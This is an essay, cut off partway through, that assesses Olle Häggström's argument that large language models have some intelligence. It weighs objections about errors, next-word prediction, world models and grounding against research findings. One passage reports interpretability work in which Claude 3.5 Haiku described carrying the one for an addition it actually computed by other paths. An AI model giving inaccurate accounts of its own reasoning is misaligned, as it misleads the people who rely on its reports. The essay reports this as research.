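# Olle Häggström on whether large language models are intelligent

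## What was Häggström responding to, and how does his argument work?

Olle Häggström is a professor of mathematical statistics at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, who writes and lectures on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). He asked whether large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have any intelligence, first in a blog post, *Are large language models intelligent? Are humans?* (2023), and then in a six-page conference paper with the same title. In both, he goes through the usual reasons for answering no and replies to each with a parity argument, which is that the same reasoning would rule out human intelligence too.

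Philosophers still have not settled the matter. In a survey of the debate, Millière (2026) describes one camp that attributes the models' performance to human-like linguistic and cognitive capacities and another that attributes it to shallow pattern matching.

### From probability theory to AI

Häggström received his doctorate in 1994 with a thesis on spatial random processes. Most of the papers in his *List of publications* from the next two decades are on probability theory. Many concern percolation, the study of how connected clusters form in a network whose links are randomly open or closed. He also criticized bad arguments, publishing articles in 2006 and 2007 on the misuse of mathematics against Darwinism and on intelligent design.

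Häggström writes that "proving obscure theorems in probability theory" had been fun, but that in mid-career it stopped being enough, and he looked for the most crucial issues facing humanity. An early result was *Here Be Dragons* (Oxford University Press, 2016), a book on several technologies that might transform society, including AI. He has since singled AI out, as his estimate of the time left before it transforms the world has shrunk, and in *Announcing "Crunch Time for Humanity"* he calls the book's AI chapter very much out of date. Chalmers' page *Olle Häggström* lists a 2022 chapter on the "common sense argument" and artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level or above across all relevant cognitive abilities. He had therefore dealt with one of the objections at length before he collected the rest.

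### Language models and next-word prediction

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) defines a language model as a system trained to predict how likely a token (a character, word or string) is, given the text around it. An LLM does this with a neural network, which consists of many layers of simple numerical operations. Training adjusts the strengths of these operations, which are called parameters.

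Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is". The network converts the words to numbers, passes them through its layers and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, perhaps 0.5 for "Paris" and the rest spread over thousands of others. In training, the penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the original text. With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.69 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.9. The training procedure adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, then repeats this over an enormous body of text. To generate writing, a program runs the network, picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Developers usually train the network further to make it useful as an assistant.

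Bender and colleagues trace the idea to Claude Shannon in 1949. For a long time, the models predicted each word from a window of about five words or fewer. The transformer, the network design behind the current models, works with much longer stretches of text and kept improving as developers made it bigger. OpenAI trained GPT-3 (2020), which has 175 billion parameters, on 570 gigabytes of text. In early 2022, the psychologist Taylor Webb gave GPT-3 abstract problems like those in IQ tests. It got many of them right, and Webb was "really shocked", as Heaven (2023) reports in *Large language models aren't people*.

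Google presented its own large model, PaLM, in April 2022. On 30 November that year, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chat program built on a successor of GPT-3. A million people signed up within five days, according to *You Are Not a Parrot* (Weil, 2023). GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, followed in March 2023. Häggström published his blog post less than six weeks later.

### The stochastic parrot

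By then sceptics had a slogan, "stochastic parrot". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had coined it for a 2021 paper she wrote with Timnit Gebru, then co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, and two others. Most of the paper concerns energy use, bias in text from the web, and datasets too large to document, but its short argument about meaning is the part that entered the debate on intelligence.

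In this view, a language pairs forms (sounds, letters, signs) with meanings. The training text contains only the forms, so a model trained on it has no access to meaning, however well it learns which forms go together. Bender and colleagues added that the generated text has no communicative intent behind it, and no model of the world or of the reader's state of mind. Readers supply the coherence themselves, because they can hardly help reading intention into fluent language. This is why Bender and colleagues called such a model a parrot, meaning a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by probability, without reference to meaning.

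Bender and the linguist Alexander Koller had made the theoretical case a year earlier, in a thought experiment that Weil retells. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages by undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable, learns to predict one speaker's replies, and eventually takes that person's place. The ruse works until the other islander reports a bear attack and asks what to do with some sticks. The octopus has never encountered a bear or a stick, so it has no useful answer.

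The 2021 paper also contains an empirical claim. Models such as Google's BERT scored well on tests of language understanding, but researchers removed spurious cues from the test data and showed that the models had relied on them. This evidence came from systems far weaker than GPT-4 and might or might not apply to stronger ones. The argument from form and meaning, however, if sound, applies to every model trained on text alone, whatever its size or scores.

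Häggström answers the claims behind the phrase "stochastic parrot" as they are commonly stated: that LLMs only predict the next word, that they lack a world model (an internal representation of how things are and how they change), and that they lack symbol grounding (the connection between a word and the thing it stands for). He does not use the phrase itself in either version of his text, and he does not address the finding about spurious cues.

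### From seven objections to eight

The blog post of 23 April 2023 lists seven objections. Häggström wrote it during a running quarrel in the Swedish press, and he brings up the complaint that LLMs get their coefficients by statistical methods only because three colleagues had just stressed it in an op-ed against him.

The paper came out later in 2023 in *2023 International Summit on the Study of Information*, a proceedings volume of 99 articles in the journal Computer Sciences & Mathematics Forum. The summit took place in Beijing on 14–18 August 2023. The journal publishes conference papers, and the conference organisers and proceedings editors manage peer review.

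For the paper, Häggström dropped the remark about statistical methods and added a conclusion and an eighth objection, which he placed second. In order, the objections are that LLMs (1) sometimes give dumb replies and so lack common sense, (2) can report only facts they have read during training, (3) are just multiplications of giant matrices, (4) only predict the next word, (5) lack a world model, (6) have no grounding for their symbols, (7) lack creativity, and (8) lack consciousness.

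### The katana question

Both versions open with a test in which the reader imagines doubting whether Häggström is intelligent, in the modest sense of having anything in his head that deserves the word, and asks him the following question. Michael is at a famous museum in France, looking at its most famous painting. The artist reminds him of his favourite cartoon character from childhood. What country does the thing this character usually holds in his hand originally come from?

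Häggström then gives a reply as if it were his own. The painting is the *Mona Lisa*, in the Louvre, and the artist is Leonardo da Vinci, which is also the name of the main character in *Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles*. Leonardo da Vinci is from Italy. The cartoon character usually holds a katana, which comes from Japan, so the answer is Japan. Häggström grants that the reply is no mark of genius, but says it obviously involves reasoning in several steps and that denying this would insult the very notion of intelligent reasoning. He discloses only afterwards that PaLM produced the reply.

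The order matters because readers judge the words before they learn where the words came from. Anyone who then wants to withdraw that judgment has to name a difference between Häggström and PaLM that justifies doing so. Häggström accuses many people of a double standard because they call the same chain of steps reasoning in a person and fake reasoning in a machine.

The reply is a little worse than Häggström suggests. The turtle is called just Leonardo, after the painter, so read literally, the reply says that Leonardo da Vinci himself uses a Japanese sword. The turtle is also one of four heroes rather than the main character. The sentence about Italy is unnecessary and introduces a wrong country that could have been given as the answer, but the final answer is still Japan. The reasoning deserves credit despite these errors, which is enough for Häggström's purpose, though calling it "impressively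 well-reasoned" is generous.

It is also a single reply, though Häggström (2023) had used a similar one that January in an exchange with the mathematician David Sumpter. That question described a man who has driven out to see "the mountain with all of the heads on it" and asked for the capital of the state directly east of him. The reply went from Mount Rushmore to South Dakota to Minnesota to St. Paul. Two chosen successes establish that such chains occur, but not how often, or how far a model can depart from familiar patterns. One reader of the blog post tried to find out by asking GPT-4 to reach the right answer to the Louvre question using only incorrect facts and reasoning. GPT-4 failed, even after the reader had told it the answer. Many people would also do badly at that task, but a test like this is more informative than another transcript of a success.

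A different commenter, defending the philosopher John Searle, objected to the test itself. The commenter imagined recording everything a person does for an hour and programming a robot to repeat it. The robot would behave like the person for that hour, but not for the next. Häggström dismissed this as a far-fetched reading of Searle. The objection deserved a better answer, because it shows that identical output need not come from identical ability. But the robot is exposed by its failure in new situations, which is still a test of behaviour, and anyone can apply that test to an LLM by asking it new questions.

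### What a good objection would have to do

Häggström allows that someone could justify treating humans and machines differently when judging intelligence, given an argument that shows that AIs of this type cannot have real intelligence but does not yield the same conclusion about humans. He has not yet seen an argument that does both.

His replies share a skeleton. The objector picks out some property P and reasons:

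1. Nothing that has P has any intelligence.
2. LLMs have P.
3. Therefore LLMs have no intelligence.

Häggström responds with a reductio ad absurdum. He argues that humans also have P, so the first premise implies that humans are unintelligent. But humans have some intelligence on any reasonable definition of the word, so the first premise is false and the argument doesn't support its conclusion. In the matrix multiplication case, for example, P is the property of consisting entirely of parts with no intelligence of their own, and a brain made of atoms also has this property.

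The objector can resist by denying that humans have P, as Bender does. Four days after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u", and Bender told Weil that people do not just probabilistically spit out words. She also complained that believers in the models are so eager that they devalue themselves to match. Horgan (2026), in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, written after a talk by Bender, repeats the second charge, that calling humans mere machines denigrates them. That charge may apply to Altman, who calls himself and everyone else a stochastic parrot. It mostly doesn't apply to Häggström, who takes it as given that humans are intelligent and rejects whatever contradicts that. Bender's first reply does apply to him, because if people do something in speaking that LLMs do not, and intelligence requires it, he cannot appeal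 to parity between them.

Another way out is to narrow P until it fits only machines. A reader of the blog post asked Häggström to comment on the linguist Noam Chomsky, who takes a different view of LLMs. Häggström replied that Chomsky appeared to be stuck in the confusions the post was meant to clear up. The reader answered, fairly, that the post had not discussed anything Chomsky actually said, and then gave a specific objection. Chomsky's theory derives language from a basic operation that combines elements two at a time, and LLMs have no such operation. This objection passes (b), since according to the theory, humans have the operation. To meet (a), someone would have to show that intelligence is impossible without that mechanism, not merely that human language uses it.

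Even if all eight replies succeed, it does not follow that LLMs are intelligent. The third line above could still be true for some reason nobody has yet put forward, just as a conjecture can be true even if a mathematician finds a hole in its proof. Häggström grants in the paper's conclusion that LLMs may lack something crucial to high-level intelligence and may stall short of human level. He claims only that the most widely circulated arguments for thinking so fail, and that the idea of real intelligence in LLMs should be taken seriously until someone offers better ones. Any positive support for the idea comes from what the models do, as in the katana reply. The computational linguist Bob Carpenter went further a month after the blog post. In *Computational linguist Bob Carpenter says LLMs are intelligent. Here’s why* (2023), he makes much the same parity argument, that a tighter definition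 of intelligence will either exclude humans or reserve the word for "human meat", but he also asserts that an LLM could not do what it does without some kind of intelligence.

Häggström asks whether LLMs have any intelligence, not how much they have. This makes his position easier to hold than it may sound. A long list of GPT-4's blunders could show that it is less intelligent than a person without showing that it has no intelligence. A reader could agree with the whole paper and still rate the models well below a ten-year-old.

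Häggström's argument also relies heavily on the word "intelligence", which researchers use loosely. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on “Intelligence” and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 researchers because it was unclear what the field means by it. Häggström offers no formal definition, but treats intelligence as a matter of what an individual is able to do. People who think it also takes something more, such as understanding or experience of the things one talks about, will not accept the katana reply as evidence. Persuading them requires answering the individual objections.

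## Do errors, training and simple components rule out intelligence?

### Dumb answers

People have collected LLMs' mistakes for years, and Häggström names the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus as someone who argues from them. In *GPT-3, Bloviator* (2020), Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis gave GPT-3 the start of a story in which a thirsty person with a bad cold absent-mindedly pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice. GPT-3 had the person drink it and added, "You are now dead."

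Häggström replies that if one stupid remark proves a complete lack of intelligence, then nobody old enough to talk has any. In a lecture in Lund, *AI är mänsklighetens största ödesfråga* ("AI is humanity's greatest question of fate"), Häggström (2025) made this point to an audience that he knew included several doubters. He asked for a show of hands from everyone who had never said anything stupid or failed at anything easy.

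If the critics mean only that LLMs say stupid things more often than people do, that is a difference of degree. Häggström adds that even the ranking depends on who picks the tasks, since he could put together one set on which he beats ChatGPT and another on which he loses.

This deals with the number of errors, but their pattern is a harder problem for him, because a system might fail in ways that nothing capable of reasoning would. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Konstantine Arkoudas (2023) gave 21 problems to GPT-4 and concluded that it was "utterly incapable of reasoning". In one, Mable has a normal pulse at 9 a.m. and normal blood pressure at 7 p.m., and dies at 11 p.m. Asked whether she was alive at noon, GPT-4 replied that the information didn't settle the matter. It's hard to imagine a person who knows what a pulse is getting this wrong. But Arkoudas chose the problems himself, so they can't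 be used to estimate an error rate, and one of them is a version of the Wason card puzzle, a test of conditional reasoning that most people also fail. His verdict was about GPT-4, and nobody could sensibly extend it to the models that proved new theorems in 2026.

Thomas McCoy and colleagues studied the pattern in a more controlled way in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). They asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The rule is the same whatever the message says, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a likely string of English words and only 13% when it was an unlikely one. When the same group tested o1, a 2024 OpenAI model trained to reason at length, it scored much better but still showed a weaker version of the bias.

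So GPT-4 was not simply applying the rule. Its tendency to predict likely text also affected its decoding, where likelihood should not have mattered. I doubt this shows that GPT-4 has no intelligence, though, because it could not have decoded 13% of the unlikely sentences by luck. People have a similar weakness. Jonathan Evans and colleagues showed in 1983 that people accept invalid syllogisms much more readily when they already believe the conclusion. GPT-4's results are decent evidence that it works differently from a careful human decoder, but Häggström never denied that the two use different kinds of process.

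Critics often say the blunders reveal a lack of common sense. Häggström would rather drop the term, as he argued in a short book chapter, *Artificial General Intelligence and the Common Sense Argument* (2022). He objects that "common sense" has become a catch-all for whatever humans still do better than AI. If so, "AIs lack common sense" will stay true until AI outperforms people at everything, and we can't use it to judge how far off that is.

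The best answer to Häggström is that researchers have tried to give the term a precise meaning. In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a test with sentences such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the task is to say what "it" refers to. By 2019 language models were scoring above 90%. Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Davis and Marcus, reviewed the test and its results in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) and concluded that it had been a poor stand-in for common sense. They may well be right, but a critic who discards each test once a machine passes it is using the term exactly as Häggström describes, unless the critic can say in advance what would count as passing.

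### Facts from training

For the paper, Häggström added the objection that an LLM can report only facts from its training. He answers that this is true of him too. He learned some facts himself, such as that dogs have four legs, and got others, such as that snakes are dangerous, from the evolutionary "training" of his ancestors. If a critic says that people can also derive new facts from old ones, Häggström points to the katana reply, in which PaLM did that too.

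The reply is correct, but models draw inferences less freely than it suggests. In *The Reversal Curse*, Lukas Berglund and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 about celebrities and their parents. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time (Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer), but could name the child when given the parent only 33% of the time, although the two facts are logically equivalent. The failure concerns recall from training, since a model given "A is B's mother" in the conversation can easily infer that B is A's child. People also show this to some degree, for example when they try to say the alphabet backwards, but few people who know that Mary is Tom's mother would be unable to name Mary's son.

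A stronger objection is that language models need far more training than people do. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens. The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child has heard fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, which is a few thousand times less. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, and by that definition the gap counts heavily against the models. Häggström's snake example gives him a partial answer, since a child's brain also carries what evolution put there, but nobody knows how much text that inheritance is equivalent to.

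The blog reader who pressed Häggström on Noam Chomsky's case had linked to *The False Promise of ChatGPT* (2023), an op-ed by Chomsky, Ian Roberts and Jeffrey Watumull. They argue that the human mind works with small amounts of information and looks for explanations, while ChatGPT takes in huge amounts of data and extrapolates the likeliest reply. They add that such a program can learn impossible languages, which no human could acquire, just as easily as real ones, so we can't learn from its success how people do it.

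None of the eight replies answers this, but Julie Kallini and colleagues tested the claim about impossible languages in *Mission: Impossible Language Models* (2024). They trained small GPT-2 models on English and on artificial languages made from it, for example by shuffling the words or by placing a grammatical marker a fixed number of words after the verb. The models learned English more efficiently than the impossible languages. That undercuts the op-ed's example, though the gap in data remains. It is also unclear why a slow learner should count as having no intelligence once it has learned.

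### Matrix multiplication

"It's just matrix multiplication" is false, and the reason is worth seeing because it explains how a network can do anything interesting at all. A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying a list of numbers *x* by a matrix *W*₁ produces a new list in which each entry is a weighted sum of the old entries. Suppose a second layer multiplies the result by *W*₂. Then

*W*₂(*W*₁*x*) = (*W*₂*W*₁)*x*,

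and *W*₂*W*₁ is itself just one matrix. A hundred layers of pure matrix multiplication would therefore collapse into a single layer, however big the matrices.

One layer of this kind can't even compute XOR, the function that is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A weighted sum of two inputs with a constant added has the form *f*(*x*, *y*) = *ax* + *by* + *c*, so *f*(0,0) + *f*(1,1) and *f*(0,1) + *f*(1,0) both equal *a* + *b* + 2*c*. For XOR, the first sum would have to be 0 and the second 2.

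Real networks put a nonlinear step between the multiplications. A common one is ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. With two of these, XOR becomes easy:

XOR(*x*, *y*) = ReLU(*x* + *y*) − 2·ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1)

| *x* | *y* | ReLU(*x* + *y*) | ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 − 2·0 = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
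| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 2·0 = 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2·1 = 0 |

The second ReLU does nothing until both inputs are 1, and then it cancels the first. Neither of them computes XOR alone.

Häggström mentions the nonlinear steps but doesn't rest his reply on them, since a critic can say "matrix multiplication and ReLU" instead and still argue that the components are too simple to have any intelligence. In Lund, Häggström called this mistake "reductio ad reductem", which he defined as observing that a whole breaks down into simple parts and concluding that the whole doesn't exist. His example was Albert Einstein. Nobody denies that Einstein was intelligent, even though his brain consisted of atoms and elementary particles with no intelligence of their own.

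I can't find a flaw in this argument, but it doesn't establish much on its own, because a bucket of sand also consists of atoms and isn't intelligent. Häggström (2026), in *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, calls the brain an "existence proof" that some arrangement of simple parts yields intelligence, which leaves open whether a transformer is another such arrangement. A critic would therefore have to object to the arrangement, for instance by pointing out that a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so can take only so many steps in a row before it must output a token, while a person can go on thinking. That is a real limit, although a model can get around much of it by writing out intermediate steps and reading them back, as PaLM did to reach the answer "Japan".

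Häggström sometimes applies the label too broadly. In a May 2026 post, *On AI consciousness, the Turing test, solipsism and Richard Dawkins' new essay*, he uses it for Marcus's remark, made in a dispute about consciousness, that these systems only match patterns and draw on statistics of human language. That remark is vague and may be false, but it describes what the whole system does, so an argument about Einstein's atoms doesn't refute it.

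### Predicting the next word

The Lund lecture also treats "all they do is predict the next word" as a reductio ad reductem, which has the same problem. Häggström gave a better answer in 2023, when he wrote that the objection confuses what a system is trained to do with what it goes on to do. Evolution "trained" humans to maximize inclusive fitness, roughly the number of their fertile offspring, with nephews and nieces counting for less, but it doesn't follow that this is all people ever do. Häggström thinks that saying GPT-4 is only trying to predict the next word when it argues for wearing a seat belt is as silly as saying that a human traffic safety advisor is only trying to procreate and isn't trying to persuade anybody.

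It's a good joke, but the two cases differ in an important way. Evolution selects genes, and the brain then does most of its learning during a lifetime, guided by hunger, pain, praise and so on. Gradient descent, the training procedure for LLMs, adjusts the same parameters that later produce the text. The traffic advisor at work isn't producing offspring, but GPT-4 at work is computing probabilities for the next token, so the critic's description of its output is literally correct.

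It is a mistake to dismiss a language model because it "only" predicts the next word. A chess player also chooses only the next move, however many moves ahead the player has looked. Häggström refers his readers to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, on how much prediction at GPT-4's level involves. In a conversation with Nvidia's Jensen Huang in March 2023, Sutskever asked people to imagine a detective novel whose last page reveals the culprit's name. To predict that name well, a model has to have followed the plot. One could reply that names on last pages are a tiny share of all text, so a model could have a very low average penalty and still be very bad at predicting culprits. The example shows that reasoning would help with prediction, but we would have to examine a given model to find out whether it has learned to reason.

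Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a rhyming second line ending in "rabbit". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before the model wrote the first word of that line. When the researchers suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line, ending in "habit". The model was still producing one token at a time, but it had selected the rhyme in advance and wrote the line to lead up to it.

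The objection is also out of date as a description of training. Developers now put their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model writes a complete answer and receives a score for it. In a simple version, the model tries the same maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The procedure then raises the probability of the tokens in the two correct answers and lowers it for those in the other six. Tokens are therefore rewarded for leading to a correct answer rather than for matching the next word in a human text. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes giving this kind of training to a model already trained to predict text, with no worked examples to imitate. The model's score on a US mathematics competition rose from about 16% to over 70%. GPT-4 had already gone through a milder form of reinforcement learning, based on human ratings, so the critics' description of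 it was not quite accurate even in April 2023.

### *The AI Con*

Bender still holds the view that the slogans express. In the questions and answers of *Stochastic Parrots*, she rejects the popular paraphrase "AI is a stochastic parrot" because she applied the phrase to language models that people use to synthesize text. She has since also called such a model a "synthetic text extruding machine", a name she uses in *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna.

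*The AI Con*, by Bender and Hanna, is mainly about the industry. Publishers Weekly's review quotes the book's claim that the AI project "has always been more fantasy than reality" and reports its evidence that promoters oversell their products, such as "driverless" taxis that usually need help from remote drivers. According to the publisher's summary, Bender and Hanna's answer to whether computers are about to be better than humans at everything is "definitely not". They also accuse people who warn of catastrophe of hype. Horgan reports that they think doom scenarios flatter the companies by implying that their products have extraordinary powers.

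That last point is aimed at people like Häggström. On 28 April 2026 he published a post in his newsletter, *Crunch Time for Humanity*, called "On The AI Con by Bender and Hanna" and subtitled "I am not offering a book review". In July he complained that the wider camp that dismisses LLMs as "stochastic parrots" or "glorified autocomplete" usually gives no arguments for thinking AI's limits are fundamental. When its members do give one, he wrote, it tends to be the argument about simple mathematical operations.

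This is unfair to Bender. Her argument that a model trained on form alone has no access to meaning doesn't depend on how simple the operations are, and it needs a separate answer. Her critics argue better when they stick to capabilities. A hostile review, *"The AI Con" Con*, objects that the book's picture of AI would have been accurate in 2020 and that Bender and Hanna admit to not using the technology. These objections weaken their claims about performance, but someone can know what a system was trained on without having used it. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, an essay on the phrase, attributes the long dispute to the lack of a clear definition and concludes that the critique is refuted on some readings and still valid on others.

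### Answers from a table

One surviving reading is that the models produce the right words by the wrong kind of process. The philosopher Ned Block gave this idea its classic form in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Suppose programmers store in a machine every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour of typing. A judge types a sentence. The machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that sentence and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and so on until the hour is up.

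Unlike the robot that replays an hour of recorded behaviour, Block's machine copes when the situation changes, because its table already covers whatever the judge says. It would pass any one-hour test, yet Block says it has the intelligence of a toaster. If he's right, intelligence can't just be a matter of what a system can do, which is how Häggström treats it. The parity argument doesn't help Häggström here either, since people don't converse by looking up whole conversations. Block has found a property that humans lack and that would rule out a machine's intelligence, which leaves the question of whether LLMs have it.

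Large language models can't literally store a reply to every possible message. Suppose that at each point in a message only ten tokens would make sense. There are then 10¹⁰⁰ sensible messages of 100 tokens, whereas the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms and GPT-3 has only 175 billion parameters. A model that copes with arbitrary new messages must somehow work out its answers from far less stored information.

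Critics who call LLMs look-up tables usually mean, more loosely, that the models rely on memorized associations and shallow patterns. *Against LLM Reductionism*, an essay opposed to such descriptions, points out that if they were right, the models should do badly on material unlike their training data. To examine the process directly, Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". It answered "Austin" without writing out any reasoning. It might have gone from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

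To find out, they built a substitute for parts of the network out of "features", which are patterns of activity that a researcher can label by looking at the texts that activate them. They then traced which features strengthened which others on the way to the answer. "Dallas" activated a group of features for Texas, which combined with another group for naming a capital to push the model towards "Austin". A memorized shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin also ran alongside this two-step route.

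A diagram like this could be wishful thinking, so the researchers tested it by changing features inside the original model. They turned down the Texas features and put in California ones taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model now answered "Sacramento". With features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta", and with features for the Byzantine Empire it answered "Constantinople", though places that aren't US states sometimes needed a stronger push. The model was therefore using Texas as an intermediate result, whereas a table of complete sentences would have no Texas entry to swap.

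I find this the best single piece of evidence against the table picture, but it is narrow. Two steps is a short chain, and each step could be a small look-up, though the same could be true of a person's steps. The researchers say their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the substitute network doesn't reproduce the original exactly. Sohee Yang and colleagues had tested the same kind of question on other models in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). They found strong evidence for the first step, only moderate evidence for the second, and large differences between types of question.

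The Anthropic researchers also studied how the model added 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit, using in effect a small memorized table for numbers ending in 6 and 9, and the two combined to give 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the one. A model's account of its reasoning can therefore be wrong about what happened inside it. This is a reason to trust the Texas swap more than the steps PaLM wrote out about Leonardo and his sword.

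## Do world models, grounding, creativity or consciousness set humans apart?

The Anthropic researchers changed a single piece of geography when they swapped Texas for California. Critics who say that LLMs lack a world model mean something broader, a coherent picture of the world that is updated as things change. Like the objections about grounding, creativity and consciousness, this one names something that people have and machines supposedly lack. Since pointing out that brains also consist of atoms doesn't answer these objections, Häggström has to argue either that people lack the thing too or that our reasons for attributing it to people apply equally to LLMs.

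### World models

Häggström argues that GPT-4's behaviour is evidence of a world model, just as people's behaviour is. Both do things that would be hard to explain if they had no internal model of their surroundings. His example comes from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked an early, text-only GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing drawings with shapes and coordinates. The result was crude but recognisable. They then removed the horn from the code, altered the rest, and asked GPT-4 to put the horn back. It put the horn on the head, so it had apparently worked out from the code which shape was the head.

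Häggström thinks it is unfair to use introspection as evidence that people have world models and LLMs don't, because we can introspect only on our own minds. He's right, but researchers don't have to rely on behaviour alone, since they can also examine a network's internals.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, did so with the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8-by-8 board and flip any enemy discs they trap between their own. The researchers trained a small GPT network, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, without giving it the rules or a board. Its top choice for the next move was illegal 93.29% of the time before training and 0.01% after. When they excluded all games starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves from the training data, the error rate was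 still 0.02%, so the network can't simply have memorized the games.

They then trained "probes", small separate networks that predict the state of each square (black, white or empty) from Othello-GPT's internal activity. The best probe got 1.7% of the squares wrong, while the same kind of probe got 26.2% wrong when applied to an untrained network.

A probe might pick up information that the network never uses, so Li and colleagues also changed the network's activity until the probe's output showed one disc in a different colour. If Othello-GPT was using this board, it should then have predicted the moves that were legal on the altered board. They tested 1,000 positions from legal play and 1,000 that legal play can never reach. They counted an error whenever Othello-GPT predicted an illegal move or missed a legal one. It made on average 0.12 errors on the ordinary positions and 0.06 on the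 impossible ones, whereas its original predictions would have contained 2.68 and 2.59 errors when compared with the altered boards. The impossible positions are the better evidence, because nothing in its training looked like them.

So next-token training can produce a world model, at least of a very small world, but not always a good one. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 small networks on chess games and tested them against an opponent that always chose the legal move most likely to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 could be made to play illegal moves this way. One, trained on 16 million human games, looked nearly perfect in ordinary games, but when games began with 60 random moves, the opponent provoked an illegal move in 86% of them.

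Balogh and Jelasity also found that in most of their networks, the board a probe could read had no causal role in choosing the move. This may not contradict the Othello result, because they read the board from the last layer, whereas Li and colleagues intervened from the middle layers onwards. A network could use the board in its middle layers but no longer use it by the last.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, obtained a stranger result. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planets orbiting a sun, and it learned to predict the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law says that

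*F* ∝ *m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the two masses and *r* is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the transformer's answers fitted *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), and for other samples they fitted other formulas, all nonsense.

Häggström could reply that Johannes Kepler also described the orbits very accurately without knowing the law of gravitation, and nobody calls Kepler unintelligent. The comparison is only partly fair, because the transformer had seen examples of the correct forces and still behaved as if different physical laws applied to each sample.

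These are all small networks limited to one subject, but tests of full-sized language models also find gaps. *World Agent* (2026) had eight of them keep a simulated world running, and all eight were worst at checking which events could cause which. In *CivWorldBench* (2026), most models did better than chance at predicting the direction of an intervention's effect on a simulated society, but they were so far off on its size that nearly all would have done better to predict no effect.

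*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) introduces the useful term "local world model" for a model that works only in some situations, and suggests that this may be the most we can hope to find in a general-purpose system. People may have only local world models too. When the psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked people to complete a sketch of a bicycle for *The Science of Cycology* (2006), some drew the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer. LLMs' world models probably have more gaps than people's, and in odder places, but that is a difference of degree. The claim that LLMs have no world model at all looks false.

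### Symbol grounding

Häggström suspects that people deny LLMs a world model mainly because LLMs have no direct access to the world. Bender and Koller illustrate this lack of access with an imaginary octopus that taps an undersea cable and learns to imitate one of two stranded islanders. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what the speaker intends to communicate, which is usually about something other than language, and the octopus receives only the expressions.

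Before the bear attack, one islander invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building it. The octopus replies, "Cool idea, great job!" because it has seen the other islander respond that way to similar messages, so nobody notices anything wrong. But it couldn't build a catapult, because it doesn't know which things are coconuts or ropes. The inventor reads a meaning into the reply that the octopus didn't intend.

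The bear story turned out to be a poor forecast. Any current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears, because its training text, unlike the islanders' letters, has plenty about them. This doesn't refute the argument about meaning, since Bender and Koller would say that the chatbot has read far more than the octopus but still doesn't understand what it reads.

Häggström replies that people don't have direct access to things either. He cites Immanuel Kant, who held that we never have access to the thing in itself. Häggström perceives a chair only through light, sound and nerve signals, much as an LLM has access to it only through text. He also thinks about quarks, unicorns, the number 42 and the Big Bang. When he thinks about the Big Bang, he is thinking about the event and not the phrase "the Big Bang", although he wasn't there. One objection is that he could only learn to think about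 such things by starting from words like "chair" and "tree", which he had learned by encountering the objects. He answers that he never encountered those objects directly.

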